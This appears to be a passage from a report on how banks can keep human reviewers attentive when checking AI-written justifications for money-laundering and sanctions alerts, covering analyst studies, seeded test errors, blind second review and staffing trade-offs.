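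In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), crime analysts used an AI tool that suggests which crimes may be connected, and they frequently checked its suggestions with their traditional methods. Compliance analysts also have professional reasons to be careful, but it is uncertain whether they would keep checking through a long queue of nearly identical alerts.

### Studies with compliance staff

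Two studies asked anti-money-laundering staff about explanations, but apparently neither tested whether they noticed false ones.

*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* showed 24 professionals two explanations of flagged cryptocurrency activity.

Participants in a 2026 study rated a narrative that followed the path of the funds higher on every measure than a list of features. They found the list tiring because they had to infer the purpose of the activity themselves.

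*Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports one month of real use by three full-time analysts at a firm looking for money mules. In feedback sessions, the analysts said the written narratives reduced the mental effort of reviewing alerts and drew their attention to warning signs they might not normally monitor.

These narratives are meant to save reviewers effort, but part of the saving may come from reviewers checking less. Reviewers who have to work out a transaction's purpose from raw data might notice conflicting evidence that they would miss when reading a finished narrative. Neither study can show whether this happens, because ratings and feedback would look much the same whether the narratives were true or false.

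The three analysts also received better alerts. The share that proved worthwhile rose from 61% under the old rules to more than 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That implies false alerts fell from about 82 to about 33 a month. This is a clear improvement, but it gives analysts fewer occasions to disagree with the system, which may make them more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

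### How to design the review

A bank can choose among several ways to keep reviewers attentive. No published study appears to have compared them in compliance work, so the case for each rests on research in other fields or on reasoning about why it should work.

One way to help reviewers catch false justifications is to have them read the customer record and the article, and record a provisional decision, before they see the model's justification. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. The drawback is that the reviewer does most of the work that the model was supposed to save. A bank could therefore reserve this method for a random sample and for alerts where a mistake would be especially serious.

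Recording the provisional decision also lets a bank check whether the justifications mislead reviewers. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a study of cybersecurity alert review in which software logged every time a participant changed an initial judgment after reading an explanation. A bank could log the same changes and have someone establish the right answer in those cases. If reviewers switch from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, the justifications are making their decisions worse.

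A second method is to review random samples of cleared alerts, which usually get no second look. A checker who starts by reading the model's justification may repeat the first reviewer's mistake, so the bank should hide the justification until the checker has reached their own decision.

A bank can test its reviewers by seeding the normal queue with alerts whose justifications are deliberately false and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test their X-ray staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons into scans of real bags. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors. If the model makes 40 errors of its own in the same period and these are equally hard to spot, the reviewers probably catch about 24 and miss 16.

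The seeded errors should be as hard to spot as natural ones, as in a test of a verifier. Reviewers should know that the bank seeds errors, but not which alerts contain them. The bank must remove the false statements before they reach a real customer's file.

In a blind second review, another person examines the alert without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the model's. This is stricter than an ordinary four-eye check, in which the second person can simply read the justification and agree. It also lets the bank estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second also found 60% of all errors, the total is

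30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one person to notice is usually hard for the other too.

Sampling and blind review can correct real mistakes, but only in the cases they cover. Seeding doesn't correct real mistakes, but it measures how attentive the reviewers are. It seems the best place to start, since a bank that doesn't know whether its reviewers catch 20% or 90% of errors can't judge how much more checking it needs.

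Adding more warnings to the screen is a less promising remedy. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid. Reviewers could learn to ignore a verifier that flags several correct claims in every justification.

### The case against more human review

A compliance manager could object that people make mistakes too, and that reviewing everything by hand delays the discovery of real crime. Torres and colleagues report that transaction monitoring usually produces many alerts, few of which lead to a useful case, though analysts must review and document them all.

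*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical payment network whose rules raise about 533,000 alerts a day. An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each alert can review 18 in a shift with six productive hours, so the network would need nearly 30,000 analysts. Since no firm could employ that many, its staff would review an arbitrary selection of alerts. The example is extreme, but even 1,000 alerts a day would occupy about 33 analysts at TikTok Pay's 12 minutes per case.

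The objection about human mistakes is also fair. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with a language model than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the model before or after forming their own opinion. But doctors with the model were not reliably better than the model alone. Reviews of such studies find that language models help clinicians on average, though the size of the benefit varies widely and many of the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

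If compliance screening is like medical diagnosis, removing the model could increase the number of mistakes, and adding an inattentive reviewer might not reduce it. This is a reason not to treat review as a formality, but it doesn't justify abandoning review. European law will require human involvement in the listed decisions. The comparison with diagnosis is also limited, because wrongly clearing a single sanctions alert can break the law.

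A bank can respond by giving people fewer alerts and more time for each. Huyut concludes that the open models are fit to clear sanctions alerts only if code checks the dates first and every doubt about a name goes to an investigator. Investigators would then spend their time on names that might or might not belong to the same person, where their judgment is most useful. If the bank still can't review all the remaining alerts, it should choose which ones to review at random or by a written measure of risk, rather than by their place in the queue.
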